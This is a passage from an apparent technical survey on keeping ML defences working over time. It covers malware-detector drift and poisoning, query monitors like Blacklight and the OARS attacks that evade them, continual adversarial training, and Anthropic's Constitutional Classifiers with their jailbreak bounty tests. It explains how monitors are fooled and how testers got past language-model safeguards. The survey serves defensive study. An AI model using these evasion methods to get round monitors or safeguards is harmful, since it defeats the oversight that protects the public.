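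Pendlebury and colleagues retested two published detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses the kind of features described above, and MaMaDroid models which Android functions call which others. The malware share in this table applies to both the training and the test data.

| Test | Malware share | DREBIN classifier, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
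| Random split | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row looks reassuring, but a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same data.

To compare how detectors decay, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT), which averages a score *f* over *N* test months:

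AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) · Σₖ [ *f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1) ] / 2

The sum runs from the first month to the second-last. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Over 24 months, the DREBIN classifier had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, while a deep network using DREBIN's features reached 0.64. The originally published scores would have put MaMaDroid first. AUT is an average, so it doesn't show how performance changes from month to month. The DREBIN classifier beat the deep network for the first few months, so a developer who retrains often might prefer it.

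### Detecting drift before labels arrive

To measure a detector's accuracy after deployment, an operator needs to know which new apps are malicious. Antivirus verdicts on a new app can change, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that they take about a year to settle. A detector can deteriorate much sooner. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained one on a year of apps and found that its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months.

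Transcend (Jordaney and colleagues, 2017) can detect drift without waiting for labels. It compares each new app with past examples of the class the detector predicted, and rejects the prediction if the app fits that class poorly. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) introduced a faster successor called Transcendent.

Both methods start with a nonconformity score α, which is higher for an example that fits its class less well. For the DREBIN classifier, Barbero and colleagues use the distance from the decision boundary with a minus sign, so apps near the boundary have the highest scores. The *p*-value of a new app is the share of past examples that fit no better than it does:

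*p* = (number of past examples with α at least as high as the new app's) / (number of past examples)

Suppose the detector classifies a new app as benign, and ten past benign apps lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9 from the boundary. If the new app is at a distance of 0.6, two of the ten past apps are at least as close to the boundary, so *p* is 0.2. If it is at 1.5, five are at least as close, so *p* is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.25, the operator would quarantine the app at 0.6 but accept the benign classification at 1.5.

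Each class has its own threshold. Barbero and colleagues tried random pairs of thresholds on past data and kept the pair that gave the highest F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps. For this step, the *p*-value of a past app should come from a model that was not trained on that app. The original Transcend therefore trained a new model for every training example, which would have taken about 1.9 years of processor time on the new dataset. One version of Transcendent holds out a single part of the training data and took 11.5 hours. Another trains ten models, each on all but a different tenth of the data, and accepts a prediction if more than half of the models accept it.

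Barbero and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. The table gives the AUT of the F1 score over those 48 months.

| Basis for rejection | All apps, no rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*-values, one held-out part | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| *p*-values, ten models | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| Classifier's own probabilities, ten models | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

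A low score for the rejected apps is desirable because it means the detector would have done badly on them. Rejecting apps based on the classifier's own probabilities helped much less.

The *p*-value methods rejected an average of 26.45 apps a day, which Barbero and colleagues compare with an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. But the number of rejections depends on the size of the dataset. Barbero and colleagues expected a 15% rejection rate to mean about 20 apps a day, so the dataset must have contained only about 130 a day, of which the methods rejected a fifth. *DRMD* (2025) cites an estimate of up to 10,000 submissions a day to the Google Play Store, and rejecting a fifth of those would leave analysts with up to 2,000 apps a day.

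The zero F1 score in the table shows only that the detector would have missed all the rejected malware, because F1 ignores benign apps that a detector correctly calls benign. Barbero and colleagues take it to mean that the detector would have misclassified every app that this version rejected. Over four years, 26.45 rejected apps a day comes to about 38,600, but the entire dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps. At least 12,000 of the rejected apps must therefore have been benign, and the detector may have been right about many of them.

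### What retraining costs

An operator can retrain on a fixed schedule or only when a drift detector raises an alarm. Either policy can use active learning, in which analysts label only the new apps likely to improve the model most. Pendlebury and colleagues compared monthly retraining with different amounts of labelling over 24 months. They chose to label the apps the classifier was least certain about. They also tested a simple rejection rule, based on the classifier's probabilities, without retraining.

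| Policy | Apps labelled | DREBIN classifier, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| Rejection only | 0 | 0.717 | 0.280 |
| Label 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| Label 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| Label 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| Label 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 30 a month, gave the DREBIN classifier more than half the improvement from labelling them all. Beyond 25%, extra labels made almost no difference to DREBIN or MaMaDroid. Rejection helped DREBIN about as much as 709 labels did, but it quarantined 10,283 apps, and it made MaMaDroid slightly worse. Even with every app labelled, MaMaDroid stayed well behind DREBIN, so frequent retraining did not make up for a weak detector. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that classifiers may perform inconsistently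 over time despite retraining.

Chen and colleagues found a better way to choose which apps to label. Their network maps each app to a point in space. Training pulls members of the same malware family close together, keeps different families within a distance *m* of each other, and pushes benign and malicious apps at least 2*m* apart. To measure uncertainty about a new app, they assume the predicted label is correct and calculate how much the app's distances from labelled apps violate these constraints. An app the network classifies as benign but places next to known malware therefore gets a high uncertainty score and goes to an analyst.

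They tested this on apps from 2012 to 2018. A detector trained only once missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier active-learning method missed 14% and theirs missed 9%. Their method also lowered the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%, and in one setting it matched earlier methods with an eighth of the labels. At 0.48%, a store that receives 9,400 benign apps a day would still flag about 45 of them.

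More recent work supports retraining only when a drift detector raises an alarm. Across the 400 experiments in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), this policy was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) describes an earlier Android study in which retraining on alarm and retraining on a schedule gave essentially equal results, but retraining on alarm required fewer models to be trained. That study detected drift by monitoring the model's performance, which normally requires labels, so the policy probably saved computation more than analysts' time.

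Other 2026 papers, including *SEED* (2026) and *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), focus on reducing the number of labels needed. *HYDRA* (2026) reports an F1 of 95.83% on apps from 2022 to 2025 with a labelling budget of 400, and the best F1 of the methods compared at every budget. But its data contain 7,607 malicious apps from 2022, 171 from 2024 and only 21 from 2025, even though the researchers lowered the number of antivirus detections needed to count an app as malware from 15 to 4. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well HYDRA detects the newest malware.

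### What a drift alarm cannot show

An alarm means that new apps differ from old ones, but the cause may be harmless. *LAMDA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying drift, names malware authors' changing strategies as the most important cause, but also lists developers' changing habits and Android updates. An Android update could raise an alarm even if no attacker has changed strategy, and the operator would have to examine the rejected apps to find the cause.

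A missing alarm is more dangerous. Barbero and colleagues point out that a new malware family may be indistinguishable from benign apps in the features a detector uses. In that case, no monitoring system that relies on the same features can recognize the individual apps as malicious. Partial overlap can occur even when malware developers don't deliberately imitate benign apps. When Chen and colleagues trained a standard version of their network on two malware families, it placed about half of a third family inside or near the benign region.

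An attacker can also aim for a normal score. In the ten-app example, malware altered just enough to reach a distance of 0.1 on the benign side has a *p*-value of 0, so the operator rejects it. If the attacker adds more features and reaches a distance of 0.9, *p* rises to 0.3 and the app passes. Moving the app further from the boundary only raises *p*, because any app far from the boundary counts as typical of its class under this score, however odd it is in other ways. Raising κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack has a similar effect.

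Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on real malware from later years, which was presumably not written to evade it. They did not test it against an attacker who knew the thresholds. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) directly addresses attacks on drift detection.

### Retraining on data that attackers supply

The risk of poisoning during retraining is especially clear when a detector labels its own training data. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, updates itself using its own predictions, so malware it misses enters the training data labelled as benign. This can make similar malware harder to detect later.

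In Barbero and colleagues' two-year test, DroidEvolver's performance was mediocre but fairly stable for about 20 months, then deteriorated because of its own wrong labels. Its drift check also rejected more correct predictions than it kept. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that the process quickly causes the classifier to poison itself. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* describes DroidEvolver as a significant improvement on more costly retraining, but relies on the original developers' results, so the later tests are probably a better guide.

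Analysts' labels break this loop but do not stop every attack. An attacker could plant a backdoor by publishing harmless apps that all contain the same unusual manifest entry. Analysts would correctly label them benign, and the attacker could later add the entry to malware. Filters on the training data might miss these apps, as they have missed other poisoned examples that closely resemble clean data. Active learning also gives attackers some influence over which apps analysts see. If analysts can label only 200 apps a month, an attacker could publish 200 strange but harmless ones and leave a new malware family unlabelled.

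Before deploying a retrained model, an operator can test it on a trusted set of older apps. This should reveal general damage like DroidEvolver's, but it would miss the planted manifest entry if no app in the set contains it. Operators can get more reliable labels by waiting a year for antivirus verdicts to settle, but they will then be retraining on old data.

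## Image classifiers facing new attacks: query monitoring and continual training

A company that offers an image classifier over the internet sees every image its users submit and can update the model at any time. It can therefore look for the long series of queries that a black-box attack needs, and train the model further when a new kind of attack appears. Unlike the drift alarms in the malware studies, which compare inputs with normal data, query monitoring compares each input with other recent queries.

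### Fingerprints of past queries

A black-box attacker usually submits many slightly altered copies of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting this pattern of queries instead of the finished adversarial example. Their system compares each query with earlier ones from the same account and bans the account if the queries are too similar.

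An attacker can get around a ban by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes a monitor that compares each query with all recent ones, whoever sent them. To show the problem with bans, the final version of the paper (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who switched accounts after every ban, got answers to 322 of 328 queries and completed the attack.

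For a CIFAR-10 image, Blacklight works as follows:

1. Round every colour value to a coarse scale with steps of 50, which removes most tiny changes.
2. Write the 3,072 rounded values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. This gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Combine each window's contents with a secret random value and put them through a one-way hash function. The result is a number from which nobody can practically recover the pixels.
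4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if it shares more than 25 of these numbers with any stored fingerprint.

If an attacker raises one colour value from 120 to 130, the fingerprint stays the same because both values round down to 100. Raising it to 160 changes the rounded value, but that value appears in only 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint loses a third of one number on average. To replace half of the fingerprint, the attacker would have to change about 76 rounded values, spaced evenly along the row.

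The attacker would also have to make each new query different from all the earlier ones. Li, Shan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew every setting except the secret value and changed just enough pixels to stay below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, this attacker used up the whole permitted perturbation after 533 queries, while the two fastest attacks typically needed 760 and 957 queries.

The 2020 version tested five attacks on four image collections. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight first flagged four of the attacks after 2 to 6 queries. The fifth, the Boundary attack, starts from an image of the target class and moves gradually towards the original, so Blacklight needed 28 queries to flag it. Blacklight flagged 69% of the Boundary attack's queries and more than 96% of the other attacks' queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries, and the false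 positive rate was below 0.1%. The 2022 version reports similar results for eight attacks.

A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, and the owner can delete them once a day to save space. An attacker could stop after each rejection and continue after the next deletion, but the fastest attack would then take about three years.

### Attacks that adjust to the monitor

An attacker learns from every rejection that the query was too similar to an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) used this information to improve six existing attacks. Its method, OARS, first searches for the smallest spacing between queries that usually avoids rejection. If the monitor rejects a spacing of 0.02 and accepts 0.08, for example, the attacker tries 0.05 next. During the attack, OARS replaces any query that the monitor still rejects with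 another random query.

Widely spaced queries can still reveal the slopes an attacker needs. In the toy spam filter, raising *x*₁ by 0.01 gives an estimated slope of 0.72 for *p*(spam). Raising it by 0.1 gives 0.70, which is nearly as useful. A deep network's slopes vary more from one input to another, so the attacker may need more queries, but the estimates do not have to be exact.

The table shows the results against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average number of queries in successful OARS attacks.

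| Attack | Standard version | Only replacing rejected queries | Full OARS | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square | 0% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |

Most of the attacks needed the adjusted spacing, since replacing rejected queries was enough only for SurFree. On ImageNet, success rates varied more, from 38% for the Boundary attack to 100% for NES. The monitor made attacks only slightly more expensive. At commercial services' prices, Feng and colleagues estimate an extra cost of less than $1 for NES on CIFAR-10 and about $18 for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

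Li, Shan and colleagues had also tested adaptive attacks, including ones that added noise to the queries or took larger steps, and found that Blacklight detected every successful one. But they counted an attack as detected if Blacklight flagged it at any point before it finished. OARS is designed to continue after rejections and needs only enough accepted queries to make progress. Attackers can therefore have a high success rate even when the detection rate is 100%, unless the owner can identify the person behind the accounts.

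Simple changes to the monitor did not stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight also reject queries that were less similar to each other, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with PIHA, a monitor that uses a different fingerprint, left success rates between 63% and 95%. OARS treats the two monitors as a single system, because the attacker does not need to know which one rejected a query.

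The owner could answer suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them, so that the attacker learns less. But if the owner does this when an attacker submits the same image twice, the second answer may be wrong, and the attacker will have fooled the service without changing the image.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of these monitors can detect at a given false positive rate. New attacks can also evade the original Blacklight system without OARS. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports one that was never detected on ImageNet, although Blacklight detected at least 95% of the runs of competing attacks.

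### Monitoring the whole sequence

OARS keeps each pair of queries just far enough apart, but the attack as a whole still produces an unusual cluster. The monitor in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for these clusters by linking each query to the most similar earlier one, which produces a graph. An attacker's queries spread out around one point, move to a better point and spread out again, so their graph grows into a large tree. Most ordinary queries are not very similar to any others. The monitor first scores how strongly the queries cluster, then uses a neural network to check the shape of any suspicious graph.

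Across six attacks and four image collections, OARS succeeded 4.08% of the time on average against this monitor, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The monitor's average false positive rate was 0.04%. Its worst result was a 20% success rate for the Square attack on CIFAR-10. On some images this attack needs fewer than ten queries, and the monitor only examines graphs with more than 15 queries.

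This is a large improvement, but Li, Zhang and colleagues also delete the stored graphs every 24 hours, which could let a slow attack escape. OARS adjusts the spacing between queries, not the shape of the graph. An attacker who knew about the graph might do better by working on many images at once or adding unrelated queries that break up the tree. Even a false-positive rate of 0.04% is high for a very large service. At that rate, Facebook's moderation systems, which process about 300 million images a day according to the 2022 version of *Blacklight*, would wrongly reject 120,000 of them.

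Other repairs change how the monitor measures similarity. *AdvQDet* (2024) uses a trained image encoder and reports stopping the OARS versions of six attacks completely, after about three queries on average. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a second check for patterns in the classifier's output probabilities over a series of queries. All of these results come from the monitors' own designers, as Blacklight's did before Feng and colleagues tested it.

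Query monitors have little effect on transferred attacks, because the attacker can submit a single finished adversarial example without sending similar queries first. Chen, Carlini and Wagner intended their monitor to be one part of a defence that also protects against transferred examples. The owner needs a more robust classifier to provide that protection.

### When the perturbation changes

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to kinds of perturbation it did not include, and accuracy can be far lower under them. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples with an L2 limit of 0.5. The network kept 69.7% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 2.08% under StAdv, an attack that warps the image slightly.

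A warp can look harmless and still be very large in L2. Suppose an image 32 pixels high has a black half and a white half that meet at a vertical edge. Moving the edge by half a pixel changes 32 pixels by half their range, which is an L2 distance of √(32 × 0.25) ≈ 2.8. This is more than five times the limit, so the network would never have been trained on such a change.

Dai and colleagues studied the case where a model's owner first trains against one attack and then learns of others. In their main experiment the attacks were, in order, L2, StAdv, L-infinity with a limit of 8/255, and ReColor, which shifts an image's colours. In their method, called continual robust training, they fine-tuned the network each time a new attack appeared, using 10 passes through the data compared with 100 for the initial training. They also tried a different order of attacks and repeated the experiments on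 CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Fine-tuning only on the newest attack can make the network forget the earlier ones. To reduce this, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits *h*(*x*):

loss = adversarial training loss + λ · average of [ max over permitted *x*′ of ‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)‖₂ ]

The permitted images *x*′ are the ones the attack used in training could produce. If the original image has logits (5, 2, 1) and the furthest altered copy has (4, 3, 1), the distance is √2, or about 1.41. The penalty resembles the second term in TRADES but measures the distance between logits instead of the divergence between probabilities. To save time, Dai and colleagues searched for the furthest copy in a single step.

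### The bound behind the penalty

Dai and colleagues motivate the penalty with a limit on how much worse a network can do under one attack than under another. Let *d*₁(*x*) and *d*₂(*x*) be the furthest that the two attacks can move the logits of image *x*. If the loss changes by at most *M* for each unit of distance between logits, then with high probability

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ *M* · average of [ *d*₁(*x*) + *d*₂(*x*) ] + *D*

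*D* accounts for the fact that the distances are measured on a limited sample of images, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The main part of the limit comes from comparing both attacks with the unaltered image. Attack 1 can raise the loss by at most *M* · *d*₁ from its value on the unaltered image, and attack 2 can lower it by at most *M* · *d*₂.

Suppose the known attack moves the logits from (5, 2, 1) to (4, 3, 1), and a new one moves them to (2, 5, 1). The distances from the original logits are 1.41 and 4.24. For the usual cross-entropy loss *M* is √2, so the limit for this image is 1.41 × (1.41 + 4.24) ≈ 8.0, ignoring *D*. The actual loss is 0.35 under the known attack and 3.07 under the new one, a difference of 2.7.

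The bound does not fully explain why a penalty on the known attack should help against a new one. An attacker who wants to raise the loss can always leave the image unaltered, so the known attack never has to lower the loss. If the new attack is stronger, the difference is therefore at most *M* · *d*₁, or 6.0 in the example. This tighter limit depends only on the new attack, which the owner has not yet seen, so support for the penalty comes mainly from the experiments.

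### Old and new attacks, with and without the penalty

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after each stage. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack known at that stage.

| Newest attack | Trained on | Penalty | L2 | StAdv | L-infinity | ReColor | All known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2 | No | 69.7% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 69.7% |
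| L2 | L2 | Yes | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 69.84% |
| StAdv | Newest only | No | 45.45% | 54.5% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 41.05% |
| StAdv | Newest only | Yes | 62.22% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.87% | 55.04% |
| L-infinity | Newest only | No | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.95% |
| L-infinity | Newest only | Yes | 69.15% | 47.33% | 42.08% | 68.62% | 36.66% |
| ReColor | Newest only | No | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.6% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
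| ReColor | Newest only | Yes | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% | 19.2% |
| ReColor | All known | No | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% |
| ReColor | All known | Yes | 68.14% | 58.5% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

Before the network was trained on StAdv, the penalty raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.08% to 48.23%. The penalty also reduced forgetting. When the network was then trained on the L-infinity attack, its accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.17% without the penalty, and from 61.5% to 47.33% with it.

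Continuing to train on the old attacks seems to matter more than the penalty. In the last two rows, each batch uses one known attack, and attacks with higher recent loss are sampled more often. After all four attacks, this method reached 29.44% without the penalty and 34.92% with it. Training only on the newest attack reached 19.2% with the penalty.

The StAdv and ReColor figures are less certain than the others because Dai and colleagues used only 20 attack steps for them, but used AutoAttack for the L2 and L-infinity results. A longer attack might lower the StAdv and ReColor figures, as it did for adversarial logit pairing, which also penalized distances between logits.

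The penalty also did not make the network robust to new attacks in general. In a separate experiment, a network trained only against L2 attacks faced twelve kinds of attack. When the attacker could choose the most effective attack for each image, accuracy was 0.10% without the penalty and 5.94% with it. Penalizing the effect of random noise worked about as well in this initial training and took less computation, but often made the results worse when Dai and colleagues used it for fine-tuning.

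### The cost of an update

An owner could instead retrain the network from scratch on every known attack. Dai and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with their own method, using the four CIFAR-10 attacks:

| Training | Total hours | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy under all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, strongest attack for each image | 61.09 | 54.18% | 37.44% |
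| From scratch, all attacks for each image | 51.55 | 54.5% | 30.39% |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 13.15 | 54.27% | 30.76% |
| Continual training with the penalty | 26.86 | 58.85% | 34.92% |

Continual training takes much less time than the best retraining method but is slightly less robust when the attacker can choose any of the four attacks. Retraining with random attacks takes half as long in total, but continual training has a clearer advantage for an owner who already has a model, because 17.17 of its 26.86 hours go into the initial training and each later update takes about three. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, however, retraining from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning, so an owner may have to choose between a quick update and a more robust model.

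All these methods require the owner to run the new attack throughout training. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) assumes, more realistically, that the owner has only a few examples of each new attack. The defence must adapt from those examples, remember earlier attacks, use little memory, and stay accurate on both ordinary and adversarial images. It combines several existing techniques for learning new classes from small amounts of data.

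According to *Continual Adversarial Defense*, performance levels off as the number of attacks grows, so a defence that has learned enough different attacks might keep working without further updates. That seems too optimistic, because testing on a sequence of existing attacks cannot show how the defence would cope with one designed to beat it. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) is closer to the approach of Dai and colleagues, because it replays old adversarial examples to limit forgetting and uses regularization to protect accuracy on unaltered images.

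### How the owner learns of an attack

Dai and colleagues assume that either a research group publishes the new attack or the company's security team discovers it. Attackers have no reason to announce their methods, which may differ from published attacks.

A query monitor could supply some of the missing examples. If it flags a long series of similar images, an analyst can examine them and decide whether they contain a new kind of perturbation. Blacklight stores only hashes, so the owner would have to save the flagged images separately. The saved images would not include transferred attacks or those that evade the monitor. Attackers could also submit fake attacks to influence the next update, as they could with malware detectors that learn from new apps.

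Dai and colleagues' definition of success leaves out the time before the owner discovers an attack. It allows a grace period in which the model may be less robust to a new attack, but this period starts when the owner learns of the attack. If attackers have already used it for six months, cutting the update from 61 hours to 3 shortens the model's total exposure time by little more than 1%.

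## Layered safeguards on language models, 2025 and 2026

Strangers can query a public language model, just as they can query an online image classifier. Perturbation size matters much less for the language model, though, because a jailbreak can have any length or wording. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives real help with something it should refuse, such as making a chemical weapon.

Developers now protect language models with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and run separate classifiers on what users ask and what the model answers. Some also use probes, small classifiers that check the model's internal activations for signs of harm. Over a longer period, developers monitor for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the defences when a new attack appears. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, the AI company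 Anthropic protects its model Claude Fable 5 with model training, automated classifiers and monitoring after the fact.

### What replaced the older defences

Classifiers and probes now do most of the screening that outlier detection used to do. They learn from examples of both harmful and harmless text rather than flagging whatever looks unusual, so they can accept a strange but innocent request and reject a dangerous one in plain English. But someone has to decide in advance which subjects are dangerous. Account monitoring resembles the query monitoring used for image classifiers.

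Refusal training now serves the main purpose of regularization, which was to make the model itself harder to mislead. Regularization in the technical sense is still used, but only as a detail of how classifiers are trained.

Defensive distillation has no comparable role, since users of a hosted model never see the gradients it was meant to shrink. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did use distillation to label data in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They trained a probe on a larger classifier's graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels, but found that yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

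### How Constitutional Classifiers learn

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The developers then create the training data in four steps:

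1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model generates further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless requests, so that the classifiers learn not to block ordinary users.

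To cover a new danger, the developers change the constitution and generate new data. They do not have to wait for real attacks.

One classifier reads the user's input. Another reads the model's answer as it appears, token by token, and can stop it partway through. The output classifier therefore has to predict from the first *k* tokens whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training loss is

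loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σₖ BCE( *y*, *p*ₖ )

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of harm after *k* tokens. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln *p*ₖ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *p*ₖ) for a harmless one. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, is the regularizer, and it continues to train the classifier to predict text.

The prediction combines the current score *s*ₖ with the highest score so far:

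*p*ₖ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₖ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ)

Suppose the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. With ω = 0 the third prediction is 0.2, and with ω = 1 it is 0.8. The higher figure matches what happens in use, because a system that stops an answer at the second token never reaches the third. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues start with ω = 0 and gradually raise it to 1.

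### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the steps no longer fail independently.

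For the human test, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards.

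None of the 113 reports produced answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. At full detail, no report covered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining reports. A fault in the surrounding software had made one report seem to succeed on all ten. Sharma and colleagues believe the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

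This result was strong, but the prototype could not have been sold as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

To see what each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different configurations:

| Configuration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | about 14% |
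| Trained model with input classifier | 2% |
| Trained model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers protected the model far more than refusal training did. The first row is low because many testers had altered their questions so much that even an unguarded model gave little harmful detail. The testers had also written these prompts to beat the whole system, so the table cannot show how well refusal training stops cruder attempts. The table has no row for the output classifier without the input classifier, so it is unclear how much the two overlap.

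An automated test used a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. On synthetic jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The test set included kinds of attack that were not in the classifiers' training data, and some designed to get past classifiers. But Sharma and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds using their own collection of jailbreaks, which may have improved the result slightly.

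The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so it most affected people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

In a public test that followed in February 2025, participants tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question, and that together they spent about 3,700 hours on the test. No one got detailed answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline universal one.

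The 4.4% figure from the automated test was a poor predictor of this, because that test used a fixed set of attacks. Participants in the public test had an easier task than real attackers, because they learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

### The successor system of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, because some harmful exchanges look harmless when only one side is examined. This made the system more robust but increased its compute use by about 50%. To reduce compute use, they added a lightweight first stage that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations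 of the protected model.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces these activations. For a mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. At each token, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights to get a logit. Training averages the logits over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd word from triggering an alarm. If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has +9, the average is still −2.25.

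Training data carry one label for each whole exchange, although a harmful conversation may begin innocently. The loss therefore gives each position *t* a weight that depends on its averaged logit *z̄*ₜ:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The weights are a softmax of the averaged logits with temperature τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1. With averaged logits of −4 at one position and 2 at another, the weights are 0.25% and 99.75%. The probe is therefore penalised little for classifying the innocent opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Attacks succeeded least often when training used both the averaging and the weighting.

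When the probe's score passes a threshold, the second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 · probe logit + 0.45 · classifier logit

Averaging the probe's and the small classifier's scores helps only if the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the small classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together also beat either one alone. However, these attacks were static. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the best weights on the same data they used for the comparison, although equal weights did nearly as well.

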